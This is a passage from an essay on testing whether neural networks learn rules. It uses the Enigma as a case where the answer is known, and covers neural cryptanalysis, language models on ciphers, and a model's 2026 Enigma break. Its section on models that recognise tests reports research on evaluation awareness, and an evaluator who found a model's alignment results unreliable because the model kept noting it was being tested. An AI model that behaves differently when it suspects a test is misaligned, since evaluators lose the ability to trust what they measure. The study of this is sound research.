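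Shen and Smith trained probes on each layer to produce the plaintext and compared the probes' output with the true text. The early layers gave roughly the right mix of letters, and word-like groups appeared only in later layers. They conclude that the model works much as people do, starting with letter frequencies and then forming words. That is plausible, but their measure compares how often each letter or group occurs and ignores where it occurs. An early layer could therefore score well on single letters just by giving a typical mix of English letters.

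### Speck and Simon

The longest effort to explain what a network had learned about a cipher concerns Speck, which the US National Security Agency published in 2013. Its smallest version enciphers 32-bit blocks in 22 rounds. Each round rotates the bits within each half of the block, adds one half to the other and mixes in part of the key.

Codebreakers often attack such ciphers by enciphering two plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and comparing the ciphertexts. After a few rounds, some ciphertext differences are still more common than others. In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained a network to classify whether two ciphertexts came from plaintexts that differed in one particular bit or from unrelated plaintexts. He used ten million pairs of ciphertexts from shortened versions of Speck. The existing method used a table of how likely each ciphertext difference was.

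| Rounds | Difference table | Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |

This small improvement helped Gohr design an attack on 11 rounds that needed an estimated 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁶, about 256 times fewer. Gohr also showed that the network used information besides the differences. Combining both ciphertexts with the same random mask leaves their difference unchanged, yet at five rounds the network distinguished real pairs from masked ones 70.7% of the time, without any training on that task. Gohr left open what the extra information was.

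Benamira, Gerault and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, took the five-round pairs that the network was most confident about and used the keys to undo the last one or two rounds. After three rounds, the differences in certain bits were strongly biased. They described these bits as a pattern, which 88% of real pairs followed. The network accepted 99.3% of the pairs that followed it.

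They then built a distinguisher without a neural network. It tries all 4,096 possible values of the key bits that matter in the last round, undoes that round with each, and looks up the resulting differences in a table made from ten million pairs. Its score is the average of the probabilities it looks up. This method was 92.98%, 78.79% and 60.28% accurate on five, six and seven rounds. It matched Gohr's network on five and six rounds but was 1.3 percentage points behind on seven.

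The method agreed with the network on 97.6% of 100,000 five-round pairs. Two methods with these accuracies would agree on only about 87% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, so the two mostly made mistakes on the same pairs. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because some pairs are ambiguous for any method. The match is good evidence that both used much the same information, but weaker evidence that they used it in the same way, since Gohr's network did not have to try 4,096 partial keys.

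Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*, identified the extra information more precisely. Combining the two halves of a Speck ciphertext cancels the last part of the key and reveals what one half was before the final round. That half is one of the two numbers the cipher adds in that round. Its value affects which digits carry, so knowing it changes how likely each difference is. On six rounds, a network given the full ciphertexts scored 79.1%, while one given only the differences scored 75.6%, about the same as the difference table.

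Bao and colleagues turned this into explicit rules. Adding the rules improved the difference table but not the neural network, so they inferred that the network was already using these rules or something equivalent. This test needs no access to the weights, but it can't show how the network carries out the rules.

Simon is a cipher that the same agency published alongside Speck. *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (2022) examined networks of this kind on several ciphers. According to Bao and colleagues' account of the result, the network for Simon can use only the differences, and it is as accurate as methods based purely on them. So the same network design went beyond the difference table for Speck but not for Simon. What a network learned about Speck, or about the Enigma, therefore doesn't tell us what the same network would learn from a different machine.

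Specialists needed years to get this far with a network of about 100,000 weights. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2024) counted 49 peer-reviewed papers that followed Gohr's, eight of which tried to explain what the networks had learned. They also found severe flaws in the methods of some published papers. One of the eight explanatory papers showed that on seven and eight rounds, a version of Gohr's network with one main block was about as accurate as the version with ten. Anyone trying to explain the larger network would therefore have had to sort through many parts that made little difference to its accuracy.

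### A secret in a model that gets its answers wrong

A network with a low score may still have learned something useful. Some new encryption schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, depend on a problem called Learning With Errors. As *SALSA* (2022) describes it, an attacker has to find a secret list of numbers s, given many random lists a, each with a number b = a·s + e. Here a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and e is a small random error. All the arithmetic wraps round at some number q.

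Say q = 11 and the secret is s = (1, 0, 1). For a = (4, 7, 9), the sum is 4 + 9 = 13, which wraps round to 2, and an error of 1 makes b = 3. Changing the 4 changes b, but changing the 7 doesn't, because the secret has a 0 in that place.

*SALSA VERDE* (2023) describes how researchers trained transformers to predict b from a and then used them to extract the secret. A program changes one entry of a at a time and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The secret probably has a 0 where the prediction hardly changes, and the program guesses a 1 where it changes most. It then checks the guessed secret s on the original data. If the guess is right, a·s and b always differ by only a small amount.

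Saxena and Lauter (2026), in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?*, found that such models almost never predict b exactly, even when the secret can be recovered from them. Using probes and interventions, they located the secret in the positional embedding, the numbers a transformer uses to mark each position in its input. They then added a training penalty that pushed most of these numbers towards zero, which let them read the secret directly from the model's weights instead of slowly changing one entry at a time.

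An evaluator who checked only for exact answers would have concluded that these models had learned nothing. No model can predict the random error in b, and a prediction can be close to the right number without equalling it. Enigma letters have no near misses, since if the right lamp is A, lighting B is no better than lighting Q. But an Enigma network that had learned every wire correctly could still score 4%, for example if it always used the rotor state one step behind the true one.

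The recovered secret is convincing because the researchers can check it without the model. A wrong secret fails on the original data, no matter how it was extracted from the network. Researchers could check an Enigma wiring read from a network's weights in the same way, by putting it into an ordinary simulator and deciphering messages the network has never seen. The program that reads out the wiring must not use the true wiring, or it could supply the answer itself, as the filter did in the clock-addition example. Any of the 17,576 equivalent wiring tables should count as correct.

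## Language models that have read about the Enigma

The tests so far require researchers to train the network themselves, so that they can withhold a rotor state, a rotor order or a wiring. They can't do this with a general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. When such a model answers a question about the Enigma correctly, it may have worked through the machine's steps or reproduced an answer from its training text.

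### What a model may already have read

Many websites print the rotor wirings, and programmers have published the source code of dozens of simulators. Sample answers are also online. In the earlier worked example, pressing A five times from AAA lights B, D, Z, G and O. Wikipedia's article on the rotors gives the same sequence, so a model could answer that question without calculating anything.

Solved wartime messages are public too. CryptoCellar's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers* links to lists of messages from 1941, recovered keys and copies of the original forms. *German Army Enigma Keys* (Sullivan and Weierud, 2006) gives the rotor order, cables, rings, and the rotors' start and end positions for messages of July 1941. For one message of 29 July, the rotors started at PCL and stopped at QHX, which takes 90 keypresses and includes a double step. The training data of a model trained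 on this page therefore includes a worked example of the stepping.

A language model almost certainly won't have seen a message with a randomly chosen setting, but it may still have memorised the machine's wiring. A network trained from scratch would have to discover that wiring.

### Alphabet shifts

Researchers first studied this problem with a much simpler cipher, the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, STAY becomes FGNL. People on the internet have long used this shift, known as rot-13, to hide jokes and spoilers, while most other shifts are rare.

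*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded rot-13 much better than a rare shift such as 2. A model that counted along the alphabet should do better with the shift of 2, since counting two places is easier than counting 13. The result makes sense if GPT-4 had learned rot-13 as a table of 26 letter pairs.

They also varied the hidden text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The cipher was the same in both cases, so the model must have been partly guessing what the text would say. In 2024 they repeated the test with an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better, but there was still a large gap between its scores of 92% on likely text and 47% on unlikely text.

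Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the causes. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 seven-letter words enciphered with every shift from 1 to 25, sorted the words by how likely they were, and had the models write out their steps. They found three influences on accuracy:

- Probability. Changing only how likely the answer was moved GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%.
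- Memorisation. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, compared with the shifts on either side.
- Noisy reasoning. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, as it would if each extra place were another chance to slip. It rose again for the largest shifts, probably because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

GPT-4 made almost no errors when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. A model can therefore have a usable rule, a memorised table for one popular case and a habit of guessing likely words at once, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between them.

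### From decoding to finding new attacks

*CipherBank* (2025) extended the tests to nine ciphers, from rot-13 to ones devised for the benchmark. It applies each cipher to the same 262 texts, making 2,358 problems, and gives the model a few solved examples. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 45% of the problems, and o1 solved about 41%. These scores are poor for ciphers that a short program could undo, but the models are now old.

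By July 2026 a team from Anthropic, ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa had released CryptanalysisBench, which sets language models the much harder task of finding weaknesses in modern ciphers. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the team's aim of showing "if (or when) AI cryptanalysis becomes a serious factor". Anthropic used the benchmark on Claude Mythos Preview and found new weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in versions of the standard cipher AES with some rounds removed.

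Anthropic distinguishes these flaws, which are in the mathematics of the algorithms, from the many programmers' mistakes that the model had earlier found in cryptographic software. The new flaws don't affect any system in use. According to Willison (2026), Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000, and the people involved mainly told it not to give up and to look for something worth publishing.

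CipherBank and CryptanalysisBench measure such different things that their scores can't be compared directly. A model cannot recall an attack that nobody has published, so the results for HAWK and AES show more than recall, but they don't show how well the model would encipher a word by hand.

### The MVUEH message

*The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) describes how a language model broke a genuine Enigma message in September 2026. A developer named Carter Leffer (Weierud also spells the name Leffen) told GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on Weierud's website. On 15 September, Leffer asked Weierud to check a solution to MVUEH, an 82-letter message of 10 July 1941 that every attempt since 2005 had failed to break.

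Astra picked MVUEH. According to *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, a web page about the solution, this message's advantages were a second copy, a recorded header, and solved messages from around the same time. The second copy mattered because the handwriting was faint and the two copies disagreed in places. Weierud confirms that the transcription on his website contained several errors.

Astra also suspected a connection with SIPVX, the next message in the receiving station's log. Alex Shovkoplyas had broken SIPVX in 2017, but its key didn't decrypt MVUEH. SIPVX contains the place name Rosenow twice in a row. After trying many other approaches, Astra settled on ROSENOWROSENOW as its crib, wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe in Python and C++, and searched for settings that would produce those 14 letters. The investigation took two days.

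In the message, the sender asks for the route of march, gives his location as "Rosenow, Rosenow" and requests an immediate reply by radio. The message is nearly the same as SIPVX. The sender left a letter out of "Bitte" (please) in MVUEH and signed his name only once.

### Checking the key

The two Rosenows in the output prove very little, because the program was searching for settings that produced them. There are about 10²³ settings and only 6 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of 14 letters, so more than a thousand wrong settings should give ROSENOWROSENOW at any given place in the message. The stronger evidence is that the other 68 letters, which the crib did not cover, came out as German that fits the crib. German has about 3.1 bits of redundancy per letter, so the chance of a wrong setting producing this text is negligible, even with a few misread letters.

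The header, GTA KCI, gives another check on the recovered key. With the rotors at GTA, the key deciphers KCI as RWD, the rotor position where the message starts. The 82 letters don't determine the left ring's setting, so a codebreaker could try all 26 settings to make the header fit. Even then, a wrong key would pass only about one time in 676.

Weierud wrote that it was "immediately clear" that the key and plaintext were correct. The key had nothing in common with the day's other keys, not even the rotor order. Crypto Cellar had already noted in July that MVUEH probably used a different key, so codebreakers could not have shortened the search with the day's known settings.

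The left rotor also moved during the message, at letter 72, and Weierud thinks this may have helped to protect it. In the recovered key, the rotors were II, V and III from left to right, and the windows started at RWD. The right rotor passed its turnover letter at letters 19, 45 and 71, which moved the middle rotor from W to Z. Z is the turnover letter of rotor V, so the next keypress caused a double step, from RZW to SAX. A codebreaker who ignored the left rotor's movement would have lost only the last 11 letters, so the transcription errors and the shortness of the message were probably at least as much of an obstacle.

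### How much Astra did alone

Weierud, who knows the work better than almost anyone, says that Astra broke the message "entirely on its own" and that a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months. But in a comment on Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), he says he has not seen all the logs, which only Leffer has. The claim that nobody helped Astra therefore depends partly on Leffer's account.

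Astra's logs contain the correct references for two volumes of radio messages in the German federal archive. Weierud had spent several weeks researching those files. His website does not give the references, and he doesn't know where Astra found them. He doubts that they mattered to the break.

The comparison with 21 years of failed attempts is also a little unfair to the earlier codebreakers. The second copy of MVUEH has a number from a collection that researchers found in the archive in July 2026. It probably came from there, in which case anyone working from the website had only the faulty transcription until a few weeks before Astra began. SIPVX, with its useful place name, had been readable only since 2017.

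### The second break

Weierud's comment is also the best source for another break that month, because he heard about it directly. On 20 September Claude Opus 5 helped to break FMNGI, a message of 31 July 1941 with 58 letters of ciphertext. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, a signature that appears in many other messages, and the other 44 letters could be used to check the key.

The French news site Begeek reports in *Enigma* that Jack Willis was the person using Claude, and that he steered it much more than Leffer had steered Astra. Kurfürst (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra a Claude Opus 5 rozluštily dvě zprávy ze stroje Enigma*, also says Claude had more hints. Weierud wrote only that the break succeeded "with the help of" Claude, so it is hard to say who thought of the crib.

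### What the breaks show about the mechanism

The breaks show that a language model can do the work of a codebreaker. Astra found a promising message, connected it with a solved one and used that connection in a search that found the key. It could not have memorised the key, because nobody knew it beforehand.

The breaks are much weaker evidence about whether a model can learn the Enigma's mechanism from data. Rejewski had to work out the wiring from messages, whereas Astra had the wiring, or could look it up, and had to find the settings. To write a working simulator, Astra had to state the mechanism exactly, which shows real knowledge of the rule. But published code and descriptions contain the same rule, so Astra didn't have to infer it from examples.

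The breaks also don't show that Astra could encipher a letter without tools. Astra wrote the programs, but a computer carried out the substitutions. We can't tell from MVUEH whether the network itself would make mistakes on a five-letter message, just as someone can write a program that multiplies large numbers without being able to multiply them in their head.

These are separate abilities, and an evaluator who wants to know about one of them has to test it directly.

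### Altering the machine

The simplest way to stop a model from relying on what it has read is to change the machine. The evaluator describes the altered machine in full, switches off code tools and web search, and asks which lamps light. The table shows the calculated answers for pressing A five times, starting from AAA. Each machine is the same as in the earlier worked example, apart from the change described.

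| Change | Lamps |
|---|---|
| None | BDZGO |
| The reflector joins D to S and F to H, instead of D to H and F to S | KDTGO |
| The reflector sends the current at F and at S back along the same wire | ADAGO |
| The right rotor moves two places at each keypress | DGWXT |

A model that answers BDZGO every time is reciting. But it would still get three of the five letters right in the second and third rows, because the current usually doesn't pass through the altered wires. The evaluator should count only the letters that the change affects, or replace all the wirings with random ones. With random wirings, reciting the published answers would score about 4%.

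The third row breaks the best-known rule about the Enigma, that no letter enciphers to itself. At every rotor state, exactly two letters now encipher to themselves. A model might follow all the steps correctly, arrive at A and then change its answer because it has read many times that this can't happen. Checking its written steps would reveal the change.

Altering only the stepping leaves a weakness. The first ten lamps of the unaltered machine are BDZGOWCXLT, which is also easy to find on the web. If the altered machine steps twice per key press, its first five lamps are every second letter of that sequence, DGWXT, so a model could pass by picking letters from a sequence it remembers. Using invented wirings as well prevents this.

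### Separating recall from slips

A model can fail on an invented machine simply because the task is long. With a plugboard, each letter passes through nine substitutions, so an 82-letter message needs 738 substitutions, plus the rotor stepping. If a model got 99% of the substitutions right, about 91% of its letters would be correct, but it would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting the whole message right. Even at 99.9%, it would get the whole message right only about half the time.

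The evaluator should therefore compare the published machine with several invented ones, using messages of the same length and giving the full wiring in every prompt. Each machine then requires the same number of steps, so slips should lower the scores equally. If the model does better on the published machine, the difference probably comes from what it has read, like the jump in accuracy at rot-13. If the scores are equal, the model is probably working from the description, at least for this task.

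The messages should again be random letters, so that the model can't use its knowledge of German to guess them. The pattern of errors also helps, because a wrong substitution spoils one letter, while a stepping mistake spoils every letter until the model corrects it.

No published study seems to have tested a language model on these altered Enigmas. An evaluator could use them, along with the earlier idea of showing a new wiring only through examples, to test each ability separately.

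| Wiring | Code tools | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Published, not given in the prompt | off | it remembers the wiring and can carry out the steps |
| Invented, given in the prompt | off | it can carry out the steps on a new machine |
| Invented, given in the prompt | on | it can write a simulator for a new machine |
| Invented, shown only through examples | on | it can infer a wiring with the help of programs |
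| Invented, shown only through examples | off | it can infer a wiring unaided |

The MVUEH break is closest to the third row, although the machine used the published wiring. The fourth row would be closest to what Rejewski did, and seems a reasonable test for a model that can write its own Bombe. If the prompt mentions the Enigma, the model can use what it has read about the three turning rotors and the reflector, and only has to find the wiring. Rejewski had a similar advantage from knowing the commercial machine.

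Leaving out the name may not remove this advantage, because a capable model would probably recognise the Enigma from letters that swap in pairs and never stand for themselves. To test whether a model can infer the design from data, the evaluator would have to change the design, for example by using the altered reflector in the third row of the first table or a right rotor that steps in an unusual pattern. A model that still assumed the textbook machine would then keep making mistakes that it could have corrected from the data.

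Evaluators would also need to keep their invented wirings private, or generate new ones for each test. MVUEH is no longer useful for this because its key and plaintext are now on the web, where they could end up in a future model's training data.

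## Where a cipher differs from the systems evaluators usually face

Researchers would test whether a network has learned the Enigma mainly to find out which methods work, so that they could use them on models of language, images or the physical world. Those models differ from an Enigma network in several ways, and each difference could mislead someone who applied the methods unchanged.

### Exceptions and missing information

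The Enigma's rule has no exceptions, so any output that departs from it is an error by the model. Natural data contain errors and genuine irregularities, and a network can learn the rule and still reproduce them.

*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. After about 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these corrupted sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. From about step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, but it still computed the right ones as an intermediate step. At the second-to-last layer, its activity favoured the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time, and only the final layer reversed this.

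An evaluator who looked only at the network's answers to the corrupted sums would conclude that it had memorised its data, when it also had the rule. (The order varies: Du and colleagues point out that some networks memorise first and find the rule later.)

Natural data are also incomplete. Suppose the operators changed all ten plugboard cables for every message and nobody recorded the changes. A network that had learned the rotors perfectly would still get only about 10% of letters right, the figure given earlier for a model that ignores the cables. An evaluator who had never heard of the plugboard would probably conclude that the network had learned very little. We know when an Enigma network has all the information it needs, but nobody knows this for a model trained on medical records or share prices, so a low score there is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned a rule.

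### Rules and stored cases in one answer

An Enigma follows the same procedure for every letter, whereas a language model may combine several methods in a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to a review of that paper, Haiku adds numbers using learned heuristics and parts that resemble lookup tables. One part responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5.

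Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of three mid-sized language models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by a method like counting round a clock. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models.

A model can use a table of last digits and still have learned addition. The table needs only 100 entries and works for numbers of any length, as long as something else handles the carries. The Enigma's wiring is also a set of tables, and it is part of the machine's rule. Asking whether a model uses a rule or a table therefore makes sense only once the evaluator has said what the table would contain. Evaluators can list the plausible mixtures of rule and table for the Enigma beforehand and calculate how each would score, whereas researchers had to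 discover the mixture that Haiku uses for addition.

Language seems to need a mixture of rules and memorisation. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes O'Donnell's work on how people might store English words. They could build every word from its parts, store every word whole, or build some words and store common combinations of parts. The mixed approach fitted English best, so a model that had learned English well would fail a test that accepted only pure rules.

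### Plentiful data and few clues

Evaluators can generate as much Enigma data as they need. They can test every case at fixed settings, or change one setting and hold the rest constant. This is harder with natural language, because nobody can list every sentence and changing one word often changes several things about the meaning. A method that needs hundreds of thousands of matched examples might therefore do very well on the Enigma but be useless for studying something a language model does rarely.

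The Enigma's designers tried to remove every statistical trace of the message, and surface statistics are almost useless to a network when the plaintext is random. In ordinary text, however, a shortcut often gives the same answer as the rule. For example, the noun nearest to an English verb is usually its subject, so a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will usually be right. To test whether the model has learned the rule, the evaluator has to find sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the shortcut gives the wrong verb.

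Results on the Enigma could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A network might learn the Enigma's rule only because it had no easy shortcut, and take a shortcut when trained on text. Another might fail on the Enigma because a nearly correct setting produces only noise, yet learn an equally complicated rule from text, where partial knowledge improves its predictions. Evaluation methods can also distinguish a shortcut from the rule much more easily on the Enigma, where the two score 4% and 100%, than in a system where they score 90% and 95%.

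### Knowing what to look for

Someone examining a network trained on Enigma can list the quantities to search for, such as the rotor offsets. Someone evaluating a language model must first propose a candidate structure, and a small difference in how they describe it can change the result. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* mentions an example from Othello, in which the results of probing a network for the state of the board depended on whether researchers described the board in the usual way or reversed the colours according to whose turn it was. Both descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is.

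The Enigma also has equivalent descriptions, such as the two ways of tracking a rotor's position, but researchers know both and can try each.

### Several correct explanations

Networks with the same perfect score can work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 scored 100%. They then copied activity from one run into another to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

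He and colleagues also built two small networks that respond identically to inputs after a fixed delay, although one contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell them apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit would identify the right network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

One network can also have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each part had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Larger networks had far more. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, probably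 because they had less spare capacity.

Researchers have begun to check whether this happens in language models trained on ordinary text. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from The Lion King to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two combinations with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model's confidence in its original answer had been low.

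*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that differently built circuits performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits researchers would get from different but defensible choices in their analysis were not interchangeable. An evaluator who finds two circuits therefore can't assume they are versions of the same explanation.

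This matters less when all the explanations agree on the question at issue. The Enigma has 17,576 equivalent wiring tables, but all of them describe three rotors and a reflector, so a network that used any of them would have learned a rule. He and colleagues take a similar approach with language models. They test a single claim, for example that some group of at most three components can carry the answer, and limit the risk of accepting a false one. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 such claims. The XOR network is a harder case because its explanations disagree about the algorithm itself.

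### Models that recognise tests

A network trained only on cipher letters has no information about what a test is, and so no basis for behaving differently in one. Large language models may recognise evaluations, in which case their test results could be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described the model's conversation partner as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. Given one real conversation and one benchmark question, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had recognised a test. When the researchers shifted the activity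 of some of these models towards the evaluation side, the models' answers more often mentioned being tested.

Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences. But there is separate evidence that some models recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output referred to being evaluated so often that the results seemed unreliable.

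Experiments with the Enigma can't show whether a method would still work on a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Giving the cipher to a general language model doesn't solve this, because a question about invented rotors looks very much like a test.

### Do results from artificial systems carry over?

These differences all support the objection that methods which work on artificial systems may fail on networks trained on natural data. The closest precedent comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common methods for studying brains to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know all of its 3,510 main transistors and how they connect.

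Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor of a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which any game can use, so a researcher who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would have been wrong. The other methods they tried also found real patterns without explaining how the chip processes information, even though the simulation could supply as much data as they wanted.

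They warn against generalising from processors to brains, but also argue that nobody can dismiss the failures just because a chip isn't a brain, since brains share many of the features that made the chip hard to analyse. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers to test the tools on trained networks because they resemble brains more closely than a chip does. On that view, a network trained on the Enigma is a better test than the machine's wiring diagram.

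Recent work on language models makes the objection more serious. Researchers often test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some odd behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 of them with three kinds of oddity, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each oddity appeared about equally often with every method. How easily four inspection tools could detect the oddity still varied widely. It was often harder to detect when they had mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise.

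Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models in *How to train your model organism*, using the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's activity favours before the final layer. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability, though the sample was small and they tested only one tool. So damage from unrealistic training can hide a behaviour, just as realistic training can. Either way, a single set of artificial models is a poor basis for judging a method.

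### What a failure on the Enigma would mean

The usual reply to the objection is that a test with a known answer can be useful without being realistic. If a method can't find the rule in a network where we know the rule is there, we have little reason to trust its results where we can't check them. Success only justifies trying the method on something harder.

This reply assumes that good methods rarely fail on the Enigma. The table uses Turing's weights of evidence to illustrate how much depends on this assumption. The chances of passing are invented, and a "useful" method is one that would work on natural models.

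| | Useful methods pass | Useless methods pass | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good methods rarely fail | 90% | 50% | +2.6 decibans | −7.0 decibans |
| Ciphers are unusually hard | 50% | 20% | +4.0 decibans | −2.0 decibans |

In the first row, as the reply claims, failing is strong evidence against a method and passing is only weak evidence for it. In the second row, passing is more informative than failing.

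Research on saliency maps shows that a method can fail a test because of the test itself. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map should change when a different network replaces the one it is meant to explain. Some popular methods failed this check, including guided backpropagation, which gave similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights.

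Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that guided backpropagation's earlier failure was at least partly an artefact of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the right map for a trained network may look like the map for a random one. They added rectangles and circles to some pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the two networks, and each map highlighted the object its network was trained to name.

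Some features of the Enigma could cause similar problems. A method that estimates the effect of a large change from a very small one might fail because a slightly different rotor position gives an unrelated letter. A method that looks for straight directions in a network's activity might miss a quantity that cycles through 26 values. Neither failure would show that the method can't find rules in other systems.

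Researchers can check this by removing the suspected cause. If a method fails on an Enigma network, they could try it on a machine whose rotors shift the alphabet without scrambling it, so that neighbouring letters stay neighbours. They could also try it on the hand-built network that passes each letter through separate stages. If the method fails on all of these, and on a known system that isn't a cipher, the fault is probably in the method.

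### Steps towards messier data

Researchers can also make the Enigma less regular, one change at a time, while still knowing the correct answers. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the figures below are calculations.

The simplest change is to garble some letters, as wartime radio operators did. If 5% of the training answers were wrong, researchers could look for the pattern that Du and colleagues found, in which a network that has memorised the wrong answer still contains the correct one. But they would have to limit the data. Greydanus's training covered each entry of the full table about 300 times, so about 285 copies would be right and the 15 wrong ones would mostly disagree with each other. A lookup table that kept the most common answer would correct the garbles without any rule. If each letter pair occurs only once, a network can correct a garbled pair only by using what it learned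 from other pairs.

Operators' habits would bring back some of the unevenness of natural data. If every message started at a position with three identical letters, such as AAA or BBB, messages of 14 letters would pass through at most 364 rotor states, about 2% of the total. A network could do very well on such messages without having learned how the machine behaves in most of its states. Operators' mistakes would add hidden variables. If an operator set the right rotor one place off, every letter of the message would come from the wrong rotor state, and only a network that was also given the earlier letters with their answers could detect the error and adjust.

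Evaluators could imitate a model that uses both rules and stored cases by training a network on messages from two machines. Half would come from an Enigma and half from the control machine, whose alphabets follow no rule, and each message would carry a label identifying its machine. A network that learned both as well as possible would score 100% on new rotor states of the Enigma and 4% on those of the control. Its average of 52% would look like a half-learned rule, although it had learned one machine completely and could only memorise the other. Without the labels, the network would also have to infer which machine produced each message.

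Lindsay points out that in any test with a known answer, an evaluator who knows the answer may be guided by it and wrongly credit the method. Researchers could avoid this by giving the evaluator the wiring of two rotors and hiding the wiring of the third. The evaluator would then have to work out the missing wiring from the network and check it by deciphering new messages.

The last step is to put a known rule inside a model that has learned from natural text. *Pando* (2026) did this with 720 copies of a small language model from Google, each trained to follow a known decision tree, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car from ten facts about it. Researchers could train a model to imitate a small rotor machine in the same way. They would need to use several training methods because of the differences Szablewski and colleagues found. They would also need to check that the model could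 still hold a normal conversation.
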